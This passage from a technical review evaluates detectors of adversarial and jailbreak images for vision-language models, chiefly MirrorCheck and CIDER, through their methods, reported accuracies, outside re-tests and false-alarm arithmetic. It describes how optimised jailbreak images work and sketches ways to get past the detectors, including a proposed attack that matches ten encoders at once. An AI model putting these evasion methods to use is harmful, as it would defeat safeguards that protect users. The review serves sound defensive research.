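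This argument assumes that ContraNet's networks respond to images roughly as people do. But they are neural networks too, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown with APE-GAN that an attacker can aim a perturbation at the defence's generator. Yang and colleagues' results give the argument some support, because the adversarial images that got past ContraNet came to resemble the target class.

### How MirrorCheck works

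ContraNet needs a fixed list of labels and a generator trained on them, so it doesn't suit a VLM that answers in free text. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, replaced the label with a caption and the custom generator with a ready-made text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. Nothing needs training. For an input picture $x$, the detector

1. gets a caption $t = F(x)$ from the VLM under protection,
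2. has the text-to-image model draw a picture $x_{\text{gen}} = G(t)$ from the caption,
3. embeds both pictures with an image encoder $I$, usually a version of CLIP,
4. and flags $x$ if the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$S = \cos\left(I(x),\, I(x_{\text{gen}})\right) < \tau$$

If an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog on a beach so that the VLM describes a red bus, Stable Diffusion draws a red bus from that caption. An image encoder unaffected by the attack still embeds the photograph as a dog on a beach, so its embeddings of the two images have low similarity.

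Fares and colleagues compare this process to an autoencoder, with the caption as the encoding. MagNet's autoencoders passed on a compressed version of the picture, which could carry part of the perturbation. Here, the perturbation can affect the new picture only by changing the caption. However, the caption also leaves out most of the original picture. Even for a clean photograph of a dog on a beach, the generator will draw a different dog on a different beach, so the similarity will be well below 1.

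The method's main weakness is that the perturbation still reaches the encoder in step 3, because the detector has to embed the original picture.

### Why it compares two pictures

CLIP can compare a picture with a caption directly, which would make the drawing step unnecessary. Fares and colleagues decided against this because models like CLIP tend to treat a sentence as a bag of words, so they can identify the things it mentions but are poor at distinguishing who is doing what, or what is to the left of what. Fares and colleagues also avoided pixel-level measures of similarity, because these would give a low score to a generated image that fits the caption but shows, for example, a different dog from the original.

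Their tests support the choice. A detector that used CLIP to compare the picture with the VLM's answer was right only 51% to 62% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Drawing a picture may not fully solve the bag-of-words problem, though, because Stable Diffusion encodes captions with a CLIP text encoder, so it can also confuse a man chasing a dog with a dog chasing a man.

### Similarity scores and detection rates

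Most of the tests on VLMs used AttackVLM, an attack meant to make the model produce a caption of the attacker's choice. In the transfer version, the attacker optimises the picture against a public image encoder and hopes that it also fools the VLM. The query version then refines the picture by repeatedly querying the VLM with it.

For BLIP, a captioning model, with Stable Diffusion as the generator, the average similarity over five CLIP encoders was 0.735 on clean images and 0.499 on transferred attacks. Other generators and encoders gave these results for BLIP:

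| Generator | Encoder | Clean images | Transferred attacks | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | Five CLIP encoders | 0.735 | 0.486 | 90.1% |
| ControlNet | Five CLIP encoders | 0.770 | 0.511 | 92.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | Five OpenCLIP encoders | 0.558 | 0.252 | 90.9% |
| Stable Diffusion | ResNet-50 | 0.574 | 0.138 | 87.0% |
| UniDiffuser | ResNet-50 | 0.591 | 0.116 | 86.5% |

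Detection accuracy is the share of all images, clean and attacked, that the detector classifies correctly. For the sets of five encoders, the figure is the average accuracy of five detectors, each using one encoder.

The classifier ResNet-50 had by far the widest gap between the two averages but the lowest accuracy. Its scores presumably vary more from picture to picture, so the two groups overlap more. A gap between averages is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

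The accuracies also depend on how Fares and colleagues set the threshold. They chose the one that maximized the difference between the true and false positive rates, which requires examples of the attack and gives equal weight to the rates of missed attacks and false alarms. This rule would select a threshold that catches 92% of attacks and flags 8% of clean images over one that catches 80% and flags 1%, although the second is far more useful when attacks are rare.

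The MirrorCheck paper argues that its method copes well with rare attacks, because performance improved as the share of clean images rose from 50% to 99.9%. But if 99.9% of the images are clean, a detector that never flags an image is 99.9% accurate.

### Comparison with feature squeezing and MagNet

To test the older detectors on VLMs, Fares and colleagues trained MagNet's autoencoders on ImageNet and had feature squeezing compare the captions before and after filtering. These are the detection accuracies, with a randomised version of MirrorCheck in the last column:

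| VLM and attack | Feature squeezing | MagNet | MirrorCheck | Randomised MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, transfer | 56% | 74% | 96% | 95% |
| BLIP, transfer | 52% | 60% | 90% | 93% |
| BLIP, query | 57% | 65% | 89% | 97% |
| BLIP-2, transfer | 61% | 73% | 93% | 94% |
| Img2Prompt, transfer | 51% | 56% | 79% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4, transfer | 54% | 51% | 66% | 67% |

MirrorCheck is clearly better than both on most of these models. The exception is MiniGPT-4, on which MirrorCheck was right only two-thirds of the time, while CIDER and two other detectors designed for VLMs reached 85%. One possible reason is that the attack often failed on MiniGPT-4, and MirrorCheck has nothing to detect when the model still describes an attacked picture correctly.

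Fares and colleagues also tried MirrorCheck on ordinary classifiers, using the name of the predicted class as the caption. They report a large lead over feature squeezing, such as 92.5% against 20.8% for FGSM on CIFAR-10. But the 20.8% comes from Xu, Evans and Qi's paper, where it is a true positive rate at a false positive rate of about 5%. By MirrorCheck's measure, a detector that flags nothing scores 50%. Converting feature squeezing's results to accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images narrows the lead:

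| Dataset and attack | Feature squeezing, true positive rate | Feature squeezing, accuracy | MirrorCheck, best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 20.8% | 58% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, basic iterative method | 55.0% | 75% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 43.4% | 68% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet, basic iterative method | 64.4% | 78% | 80.0% |

MirrorCheck is still ahead in every comparison, but its lead in the last row is only two points, and its figures are the best of twelve combinations of generator and encoder.

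The comparison with MagNet on CIFAR-10 has a different problem, which is that it measures only detection. MagNet leaves small perturbations, such as those from Carlini–Wagner attacks, to its reformer, which repairs the image without flagging it. With similarity averaged over encoders, MirrorCheck detected these attacks with 70.5% accuracy, against 53.0% for MagNet. Against a strong FGSM attack, which changed each value by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, MagNet was slightly ahead, at 88.5% to 84.5%.

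### When the attack has already fooled the encoder

In the tests that attacked UniDiffuser, a VLM that can both caption and draw pictures, one result is much worse than the rest. When the detector used only the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32, transferred attacks had an average similarity of 0.804, compared with 0.751 for clean images, so the detector rated the attacked pictures as more consistent with their captions. When UniDiffuser also drew the pictures, the averages were almost equal, and accuracy was 47%.

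This is what one would expect if the attack had used the same encoder. The attacker picks a target caption, gets a picture that fits it, and perturbs the original until the encoder gives it an embedding close to that of the target picture. MirrorCheck then draws its own picture from the same caption and asks the same encoder whether the two match. The attack has already made sure that they do. (With ControlNet as the generator, the similarity on attacked images fell to 0.554 and the problem disappeared, for reasons that are unclear.)

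Fares and colleagues foresaw the danger of relying on one encoder, and average the similarity over $n$ of them:

$$S_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos\left(I_k(x),\, I_k(x_{\text{gen}})\right)$$

An attack that fools one encoder then has less influence on the score. The randomised version of MirrorCheck also picks a random generator and, for each image, random encoders from a larger collection.

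MirrorCheck's other protection is a "one-time-use" encoder. Before each check, the detector adds a little random noise $\gamma$ to the encoder's weights $\phi$, so that $\hat\phi = \phi + \gamma$. The attacker can't know the exact encoder in advance, because the detector adds the noise only after the picture arrives.

The noise has to be strong enough to disrupt an attack but weak enough to leave the encoder working. Fares and colleagues tested this by adding noise to all the weights of ViT-B/32. "Attacked" means transferred attacks:

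| Noise scale | BLIP, clean | BLIP, attacked | UniDiffuser, clean | UniDiffuser, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.728 | 0.478 | 0.751 | 0.804 |
| 0.0003 | 0.731 | 0.486 | 0.752 | 0.803 |
| 0.001 | 0.741 | 0.506 | 0.755 | 0.778 |
| 0.01 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.717 |

MirrorCheck recommends a scale between 0.0001 and 0.01. The BLIP columns show the reason, since the encoder still separates the two groups at scales up to 0.001 but gives almost every pair of pictures the same score at 0.01.

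The UniDiffuser columns are less encouraging. The attack had already fooled this encoder, and it kept fooling the noisy versions until the noise made them useless. Adding noise to only one early layer worked better. At a scale of 0.1, it lowered the attacked images' score to 0.698, below the clean images' 0.785, though it also narrowed the gap for BLIP. An encoder with slightly altered weights seems to keep most of the original's weaknesses, much as MagNet's eight autoencoders shared theirs.

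### What the adaptive tests allowed the attacker to know

An attacker who knows about MirrorCheck has to make the VLM produce the wrong caption while keeping the similarity high. Gradients can't pass through the caption because it is a sequence of discrete words. Fares and colleagues got around this with an adapter, a small network that converts the VLM's internal representation into the form that Stable Diffusion normally computes from a caption. They trained it on 34,000 clean ImageNet pictures. As in BPDA, the attack generates its pictures from the real caption and uses the adapter only to compute the gradient.

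In an early test, the attacker had access to the VLM, the generator, the adapter and between one and five of the detector's encoders. The adaptive attack was less effective at making the VLM produce the target caption. The VLM's captions had an average similarity to the target of 0.73 under the ordinary attack and 0.60 to 0.67 under the adaptive one. It's hard to tell from these numbers how many attacks failed, since CLIP similarity tends to be well above zero even for unrelated captions.

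A later test gave the attacker the VLM, the generators, the detection method and all ten encoders in the collection. The only things hidden were the random choices: which encoders the detector would pick for a given image and what noise it would add. The attacker therefore optimised against all ten, averaging over the randomness:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L_F(x + \delta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[ 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j \right]$$

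Here $L_F$ is low when the VLM gives the target caption, $S_j$ is the similarity computed with encoder $j$, $N$ is 10, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The budget was 8/255.

MirrorCheck's accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders and low or medium noise, and above 98% with seven or more encoders at every noise level. With a single encoder and the strongest noise, it was 71%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from using many encoders.

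These are the right assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but the test used only ten pairs of image and target caption, with 100 PGD steps each. A detector that misses a quarter of such attacks would still catch all ten about one time in 18. The gradient also had to pass through an adapter trained only on clean images, so the attack may have failed because the gradient gave it poor directions.

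The defence could be tested more directly. An attacker who wants a particular caption knows roughly what MirrorCheck will draw from it, and can make a similar picture beforehand. The attacker then only has to perturb the original image so that its embedding is close to that picture's in all ten encoders, which requires no adapter and no gradient through the generator. The transferred attack on UniDiffuser did this for one encoder by accident. Doing it for ten at once is harder and may not be possible within 8/255, but Carlini and Wagner did something similar against 32 autoencoders when they broke MagNet.

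### Attacks that leave the caption accurate

MirrorCheck depends on the attack causing an incorrect caption or classification, which is how Fares and colleagues define the attacker's goal. A jailbreak image only has to get past the VLM's refusals, and the VLM can still describe the picture correctly. If the VLM correctly captions a perturbed photograph of a panda, the generator draws a panda, and the two images are as similar as they would be for a clean photograph.

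The detector could draw the VLM's actual answer instead of a caption. A harmful answer would probably produce a picture unlike the photograph, but so would many innocent ones. If a user asks how many people are in a photograph and the VLM answers "three", the generator has almost no information about the rest of the scene. The detector could also miss the hidden perturbations that Zhang and colleagues used to add spam links to answers, because the rest of the answer is still sensible and a picture drawn from it could look much like the original.

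Vague captions cause trouble even when the attack does change the content. "An animal outdoors" fits thousands of photographs, and the generator will draw only one of them. The tests on classifiers give some idea of the effect, because a class name is a very short caption. On CIFAR-10, with Stable Diffusion, the average similarity was 0.667 for clean images and 0.553 for FGSM images, a gap about half as wide as BLIP's. With ControlNet the gap was only 0.063. (CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny and blurry, which can't have helped.)

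A caption can also leave out the detail that the attack changed. If an attack changes the price that a VLM reads from a photographed receipt, the caption may still be "a receipt on a table", and the image will then pass the check.

MirrorCheck has the opposite problem with scenes that the generator draws badly, because clean pictures of them will score low. Its tests used photographs of everyday things, which text-to-image models draw well. A medical scan, a circuit diagram or a screenshot full of text would be much harder to recreate from a caption. Fares and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold for each generator and encoder, but a threshold low enough to accept clean screenshots might also accept many attacked photographs.

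### Computing cost

The full check takes about 15 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card: 0.2 seconds for the caption, 5 for the drawing and 10 for the similarity calculation. Fares and colleagues report that cutting the generator from 50 denoising steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds, with little loss of accuracy. That total equals the caption time plus a fifth of the original drawing time, so it seems to leave out the similarity calculation. Unless that calculation also gets faster, the full check would still take about 11 seconds.

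## CIDER: measuring how denoising moves an image relative to the text

MirrorCheck looks for a mismatch between a picture and the VLM's caption, so it can miss a jailbreak image that the VLM still describes correctly. CIDER (short for "cross-modality information detector"), by Xu and colleagues, compares the picture with the user's question instead. It measures how similar the two are, denoises the picture, measures again, and treats a large drop in similarity as a sign of attack. When it flags an image, the system refuses to answer.

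CIDER targets jailbreak images made by optimisation. Xu and colleagues did not design it for images that contain a written harmful request, which they expect text-recognition software to catch.

### The premise

Xu and colleagues reason that the perturbation works by copying harmful content from the request into the picture. If so, the perturbation should move the picture's embedding towards the request's embedding, and denoising should move it partway back. A clean photograph contains no such content, so denoising should barely change its similarity to the request.

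They checked this with the image and text encoders of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. They paired each of 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with five jailbreak images made with a 2024 attack by Qi and colleagues and five clean photographs from ImageNet. This gave 200 attacked pairs and 200 clean ones. For almost every request, the jailbreak images were more similar to the text than the clean photographs were.

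This fits the premise, but there are other possible explanations. The attack optimises only the likelihood of a harmful answer, so any rise in similarity is a side effect. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) say in *MMJ-Bench*, a comparison of attacks and defences by a group that overlaps with CIDER's, that Qi and colleagues' attack makes a universal image that works with any harmful request. Such an image can hardly carry the content of one particular request. It may have moved towards harmful requests in general, or towards text of any kind, and an experiment with only harmful requests can't distinguish between these possibilities. The clean photographs also seem not to have been the originals of the jailbreak images, so some of the gap may come from what the pictures show.

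### Why absolute similarity failed

The simplest detector would flag any picture that is too similar to a harmful request. Xu and colleagues found that this works badly, because similarity varies so much from one request to another that the clean and attacked groups overlap. These invented numbers show the problem:

| Pair | Similarity before | Similarity after denoising | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
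| Request A, jailbreak image | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Request A, clean photograph | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Request B, jailbreak image | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Request B, clean photograph | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

For each request, the jailbreak image is more similar to the text than the clean photograph is. But a similarity cutoff low enough to catch the jailbreak image at 0.17 also flags the clean photograph at 0.20. Using the drop in similarity after denoising avoids this problem because it compares each image-text pair before and after denoising, and a threshold of 0.03 on the drop classifies all four pairs correctly.

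Another problem with a cutoff on absolute similarity is that high similarity is normal, because people usually ask about the picture they upload.

### The rule

CIDER flags a picture if

$$\cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{original}}) - \cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{denoised}}) > \tau$$

where the three embeddings are those of the question, the original picture and the denoised picture, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The denoiser is a diffusion model of the kind that DiffPure uses. It runs for 350 steps, and CIDER repeats the comparison every 50 steps and raises an alarm if any of the drops is too large. This is the same as comparing the original similarity with the lowest one reached during denoising.

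Suppose the similarity of the jailbreak image for request A falls from 0.26 to 0.25 after 50 steps, 0.24 after 100 and 0.225 after 150, and eventually to 0.21. The drop after 150 steps is 0.035, which exceeds the threshold of 0.03, so CIDER replaces the VLM's answer with a fixed refusal. If no drop exceeds the threshold, the VLM receives the original image and the question as usual.

The rule is closely related to the shift score from the start. Scale the embeddings to length 1, and call them $t$ for the text, $u$ for the original picture and $v$ for the denoised one. The drop is then

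$$t \cdot u - t \cdot v = t \cdot (u - v)$$

which is the part of the picture's movement that lies along the direction of the text. The ordinary shift $s = 1 - u \cdot v$ counts movement in every direction. Because $\|u - v\|^2 = 2s$, the drop can never exceed $\sqrt{2s}$. A drop of 0.05 is therefore possible with a shift of only 0.00125, if all the movement is away from the text. A much larger movement at right angles to the text has no effect on CIDER.

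Ignoring this sideways movement may help, because denoising also moves the embeddings of clean pictures by removing texture and fine detail. In the 2024 tests on JPEG compression and other mild changes, LLaVA's embeddings moved almost as far for clean pictures as for adversarial ones. However, CIDER's score depends on the question as well as the picture, so the same picture can pass with one question and fail with another.

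### What the 95% pass rate covers

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean pairs pass, where a clean pair is a clean photograph with a harmful request. They chose 95% by comparing true and false positive rates at pass rates from 80% to 100%, in steps of one point. This comparison required examples of the attack.

The threshold appears to rest on the five clean photographs from the first experiment, which is very few for estimating a false positive rate. The published formula also uses a single denoised picture, while the detector uses the largest drop among several. If Xu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on one checkpoint, more than 5% of clean pairs will fail at at least one checkpoint.

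The choice of text probably matters more. A harmful request has little to do with a random ImageNet photograph, so the pair has little similarity for denoising to reduce. But when someone uploads a picture of a dog and asks about its breed, the question matches the picture. If denoising blurs the dog and the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.26, the drop of 0.04 exceeds the threshold in the example above, and CIDER refuses an innocent question, which the calibration does nothing to prevent.

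### Detection rates and speed

In the main test, Xu and colleagues paired 160 other HarmBench requests with Qi and colleagues' jailbreak images. CIDER detected 79.7% of the attacked pairs. It reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL were less vulnerable without CIDER, and with it their rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively.

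The baseline was JailGuard, a detector from 2023 that makes several altered copies of an input, has the VLM answer each one, and flags the input if the answers differ too much. It relies on jailbreaks being fragile, so that the VLM answers some copies and refuses others. A VLM that seldom refuses gives it little to work with, and many answers take a long time to generate. CIDER uses LLaVA's encoders whichever VLM it protects, so its detection rate is the same for all of them:

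| VLM | JailGuard, detected | CIDER, detected | Time, no defence | Time, JailGuard | Time, CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.5% | 79.7% | 6.4 s | 53.2 s | 7.4 s |
| InstructBLIP | 32.3% | 79.7% | 5.5 s | 47.8 s | 6.5 s |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.5% | 79.7% | 37.0 s | 313.8 s | 38.0 s |
| Qwen-VL | 77.5% | 79.7% | 6.0 s | 48.5 s | 7.0 s |
| GPT-4V | 94.0% | 79.7% | 7.6 s | 61.0 s | 8.6 s |

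CIDER adds about one second per input. Its lead over the other detector in detection is harder to judge, because Xu and colleagues did not compare the two at the same false positive rate.

CIDER did about as well on requests from another collection, RedTeam-2k, detecting 81.4% of attacked pairs. It detected 93.9% against ImgJP, another optimisation attack, and attack success on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 61% to 3.5%.

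In the main test, CIDER missed a fifth of the attacked pairs, yet no attack on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded. If the misses had been unrelated to whether the attack worked, about 12% of the pairs would still have produced harmful answers. On MiniGPT-4, 9% still did, which is close to the rate expected if the misses were unrelated to the attack's success. A speculative explanation is that CIDER may be better at spotting attacks that work on LLaVA because it uses LLaVA's encoders.

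### A handful of jailbreak images

Xu and colleagues describe the main test as 800 pairs made from 160 requests, which implies five jailbreak images, but there may have been only four. CIDER's reported detection rate of 79.69% doesn't match any whole number of pairs out of 800. It does match 510 out of 640, and 640 is 160 requests times four images. JailGuard's percentages fit 800 pairs but not 640, so the two detectors may not have been tested on exactly the same pairs.

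The 800 pairs are far from independent, because each of the five pictures appears 160 times, so the margin of error is larger than the roughly 3 percentage points that 800 independent pairs would give. A detector that caught four of the pictures with every request and always missed the fifth would also score 80%, but that wouldn't show that it catches 80% of jailbreak images in general.

Xu and colleagues also did not test an attack optimised against CIDER. None of their attackers knew CIDER was in use, so the results meet only the bare minimum that Carlini and colleagues set for a defence.

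### Refusing instead of cleaning

Denoising lowered the similarity between the jailbreak images and the requests, but the denoised images still often jailbroke the VLM. Xu and colleagues concluded that denoising reduces the harmful information in an image without eliminating it, so CIDER refuses flagged inputs instead of answering from the denoised image.

The controls in *MMJ-Bench* suggest another explanation. Weng and colleagues also sent 200 harmful requests to each VLM with no picture and with a blank one. These are the shares that produced harmful answers, as judged by HarmBench's classifier:

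| VLM | No picture | Blank picture | Qi attack, budget 16/255 | Qi attack, no budget | ImgJP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.0% | 59.0% | 58.5% | 48.5% | 57.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 30.0% | 60.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 51.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 17.5% | 10.5% | 38.0% | 45.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 7.0% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% |

On LLaVA-1.5, a blank picture was as effective as any of the optimised ones. Its safety training seems to weaken as soon as a request comes with a picture, whatever the picture shows. No denoiser can fix that, so the failure of the cleaned images on LLaVA is weak evidence that a harmful perturbation survived. (Weng and colleagues made the Qi images with a different VLM and transferred them to LLaVA. Images optimised on LLaVA itself might have done better than a blank one.)

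CIDER's best result, a fall in attack success from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5, shows that it refused the inputs that would otherwise have succeeded. But denoising should hardly change a blank picture, so CIDER would probably let through a harmful request paired with one. LLaVA would then answer about as many harmful requests as it does without a defence.

InstructBLIP gives a cleaner test because the optimised pictures succeeded far more often than a blank one on it. CIDER cut ImgJP's success rate on this model from 43% to 0.6%. But the baseline is unstable, since in the CIDER paper the same attack on the same VLM succeeded only 4% of the time without a defence.

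The diffusion model was the better denoiser overall, but a much simpler filter gave most of the same protection. When Xu and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with non-local means, one of the filters in feature squeezing, average attack success across four VLMs rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. Almost all of the increase came from LLaVA-1.5, where attack success rose from 0% to 8.1%. The average score on ordinary tasks fell from 18.5 to 17.2 out of 100.

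### The cost on ordinary tasks

To measure how much CIDER reduces performance on harmless inputs, Xu and colleagues used MM-Vet, a set of questions about pictures that tests recognition, reading, general knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and mathematics. CIDER lowered overall performance by about 30%. Scores for recognition, knowledge and writing fell most, while those for reading, spatial awareness and mathematics hardly changed.

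A 5% false positive rate can't easily explain the 30% loss. A refusal presumably scores zero, so refusing 5% of the questions at random would lower the score by about 5%. A 30% loss suggests that CIDER refused about 30% of these questions. If denoising removes more similarity when the picture and question match, calibrating on harmful requests with unrelated photographs would have this effect. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the strictness of refusing outright and suggest several thresholds for different kinds of content. They did not test whether the calibration caused it.

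Weng and colleagues found a similar loss. Averaged over six VLMs, the MM-Vet score fell by 35%, with individual losses from 14% on LLaVA-1.6 to 51% on InstructBLIP. But for the four VLMs that both papers cover, the scores with CIDER are identical (19.1 out of 100 for LLaVA-1.5, for example). Weng and colleagues probably reused the earlier results, so their confirmation is not fully independent.

They also confirmed the protection against optimised images. These are the average rates of attack success over the six VLMs:

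| Attack | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, budget 16/255 | 36.5% | 24.1% | 4.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, budget 64/255 | 36.6% | 26.5% | 12.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, no budget | 39.8% | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| ImgJP | 42.1% | 20.8% | 2.7% |

CIDER did best on the last two attacks, whose optimisation starts from random noise. The resulting images look nothing like ordinary photographs, and a denoiser is likely to change them drastically. A faint perturbation of a real photograph would be a harder test, but even the smallest perturbation budget tested is twice the 8/255 common in work on classifiers.

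VLGuard, which retrains the VLM on examples of unsafe requests, offered comparable protection without the same loss of performance. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the success rate of all these attacks to 0%, and the MM-Vet score was practically unchanged, at 30.7 compared with 30.6. It protected Qwen-VL much less. Developers also need access to the model's weights to use VLGuard, whereas CIDER works with models available only through an online service.

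### Tests by other groups

The outside results are much worse. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran CIDER, MirrorCheck and JailGuard on three newer VLMs. (This is a different group from the Liang and colleagues who built the adaptive filter in 2017.) They used five attacks, with 400 harmless questions about matching pictures as the clean inputs. The table gives the average AUROC over the five attacks, and the share of attacks detected when the threshold allows 1% false positives:

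| VLM | CIDER, AUROC | MirrorCheck, AUROC | JailGuard, AUROC | CIDER, detected at 1% | MirrorCheck, detected at 1% | JailGuard, detected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.451 | 0.552 | 0.729 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.616 | 0.490 | 0.526 | 4.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| CogVLM | 0.418 | 0.578 | 0.737 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 20.9% |

On two of the three VLMs, CIDER's average is below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. At a 1% false positive rate, CIDER and MirrorCheck miss nearly all adversarial images.

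Only two of the five attacks optimise the pixels with gradients throughout, and one of them is the Qi attack that Xu and colleagues used. CIDER's AUROC on that attack was 0.844 with Qwen2.5-VL, but 0.427 with CogVLM and 0.349 with LLaVA-1.6. With LLaVA-1.6, CIDER scored a random clean input as more suspicious than a random attacked one about 65% of the time. So unsuitable attacks explain only part of the poor average.

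*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from largely the same group, used six attacks and took its clean questions from MM-Vet2, the successor to MM-Vet. CIDER's average scores ranged from 0.443 to 0.567, and MirrorCheck's from 0.503 to 0.596.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found slightly better results. CIDER averaged 0.655 on both LLaVA and Qwen-VL, while MirrorCheck averaged 0.669 and 0.708. The attacks mostly used written text and generated pictures, which CIDER was not designed to detect because they contain no optimised perturbation. The MirrorCheck figures come from a reimplementation, because the original code was not public.

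Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless inputs that look suspicious. CIDER wrongly flagged 12.4% of these, compared with 21.0% for MirrorCheck on LLaVA. Only 12.9% of the inputs it flagged in that test were real attacks. If the test had equal numbers of harmless and attacked inputs, as their other tests did, CIDER caught about 2% of the attacks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested CIDER on harmful requests disguised in eleven ways, including code, formal logic and pictures of written text. They counted a request as answered if any of the eleven disguises worked. CIDER blocked up to 9% of the attack inputs, but for every request that had succeeded without it, at least one disguise still got through. They describe this as a mismatch with CIDER's purpose and not a defect, since these pictures have no perturbation to remove. They also warn in their supplement that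 some scores predate a code correction that made two of the attacks stronger, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general result.

### Why the results diverge

Every outside paper that tests CIDER, except *Blind, Not Weak*, introduces a competing detector, so its authors had little reason to tune CIDER carefully. But the tests also differ in ways that could account for most of the disagreement.

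Xu and colleagues used harmful requests in both the clean and the attacked pairs, so only the picture differed between the groups. Liang and colleagues compared harmless questions about clean pictures with attacked harmful ones. A detector could do very well on their test by recognising harmful requests, without detecting any perturbation, but CIDER has no means of recognising them. Liang and colleagues' own detector uses the VLM's internal activity to learn to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and its average AUROC was 0.9999.

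Harmless questions that match their pictures may also raise the scores of the clean group, because denoising can destroy similarity that has nothing to do with an attack, as with the dog above. If this happens often enough, clean inputs will show larger drops than attacked ones, and the AUROC will fall below 0.5. This is an inference, but it would explain both the reversed scores and the 30% loss on MM-Vet.

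The choice of clean inputs affects AUROC. When Liang and colleagues replaced their clean inputs with questions from MM-Vet2 and kept the attacks the same, CIDER's average AUROC fell from 0.616 to 0.490 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.451 to 0.394 on LLaVA-1.6. It hardly changed on CogVLM. JailGuard's AUROC fell more than CIDER's on LLaVA-1.6, from 0.729 to 0.481.

Harmless questions are closer to what a deployed detector would receive, so these tests are a better guide to practical use. The original test better isolates the effect of the picture. A test that combined harmless and harmful questions with clean and perturbed versions of the same pictures would serve both purposes, but none of these papers reports one.

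The text can interfere with CIDER in other ways. In the MML attack, the picture contains mirrored writing, and the accompanying text is a cover story about designing a game. The picture's similarity to a cover story is a poor indicator of the hidden request, and CIDER's AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.25. The UMK attack perturbs the picture and also puts optimised text before the request, which changes the text embedding that CIDER relies on. CIDER's AUROC on UMK ranged from 0.13 to 0.50.

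CIDER can also succeed for reasons unrelated to its premise. CIDER's best result in the companion paper was 0.942 on Qwen2.5-VL, against an attack that presents the request as a flowchart, without any adversarial perturbation. Denoising probably makes the flowchart's text harder to read, which lowers the image's similarity to the question.

Liang and colleagues also seem to have changed the encoder. One of their attacks, HADES, is a fixed set of pictures, which they used unchanged with all three VLMs. With a single encoder, CIDER's AUROC on these pictures should have been nearly the same each time, but it was 0.598, 0.740 and 0.565, so they probably used each VLM's own encoders. In Zhang and colleagues' test, CIDER's results for LLaVA and Qwen-VL are identical to three decimal places, as one would expect from a fixed encoder. The size of the drop depends on the embedding space, so a premise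 that Xu and colleagues checked only on LLaVA-1.5 may not hold in another one.

Finally, any of these tests that uses a universal jailbreak image has a small sample of attack images. MirrorCheck's AUROC against the Qi attack was 0.933 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.362 on Qwen2.5-VL. MirrorCheck doesn't use the question, so if Liang and colleagues attacked each VLM with only one or a few images, each figure mostly reflects how unusual those images and their captions happened to be.

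### When attacks are rare

Even the original detection rate would cause trouble in ordinary use. If a share $\pi$ of all images is adversarial, and the detector has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of flagged images that are real attacks is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The earlier example of a detector with 80% detection and 5% false alarms assumed one attack per thousand uploads. If only one image in 10,000 is adversarial, about 0.16% of flagged images are adversarial at the same rates. Since CIDER refuses every image it flags, it would turn away roughly 625 innocent users for each attack it stops.

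If the false positive rate on ordinary questions is nearer 30%, as the MM-Vet results suggest, only about one flag in 3,750 is a real attack. A false positive rate of 1% would still produce about 10,000 false alarms per million images. At that rate, CIDER caught at most 4.2% of attacks on average in Liang and colleagues' tests, so only about four of the roughly 10,000 flags would be real attacks.

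For half of the flagged images to be adversarial at an 80% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one clean image in 12,500. None of these experiments could measure a rate that low. A tester would need to run about 37,500 clean images without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and Liang and colleagues used 400.

The calculation changes a lot where attacks are common. If one image in ten is adversarial, then with 80% detection and a 5% false alarm rate, 64% of flagged images are adversarial. CIDER could also serve as a quick first check that sends flagged inputs to a slower detector, so that a false alarm would delay the user's answer rather than block it.

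## DiffCAP and purifiers for agents that read web pages

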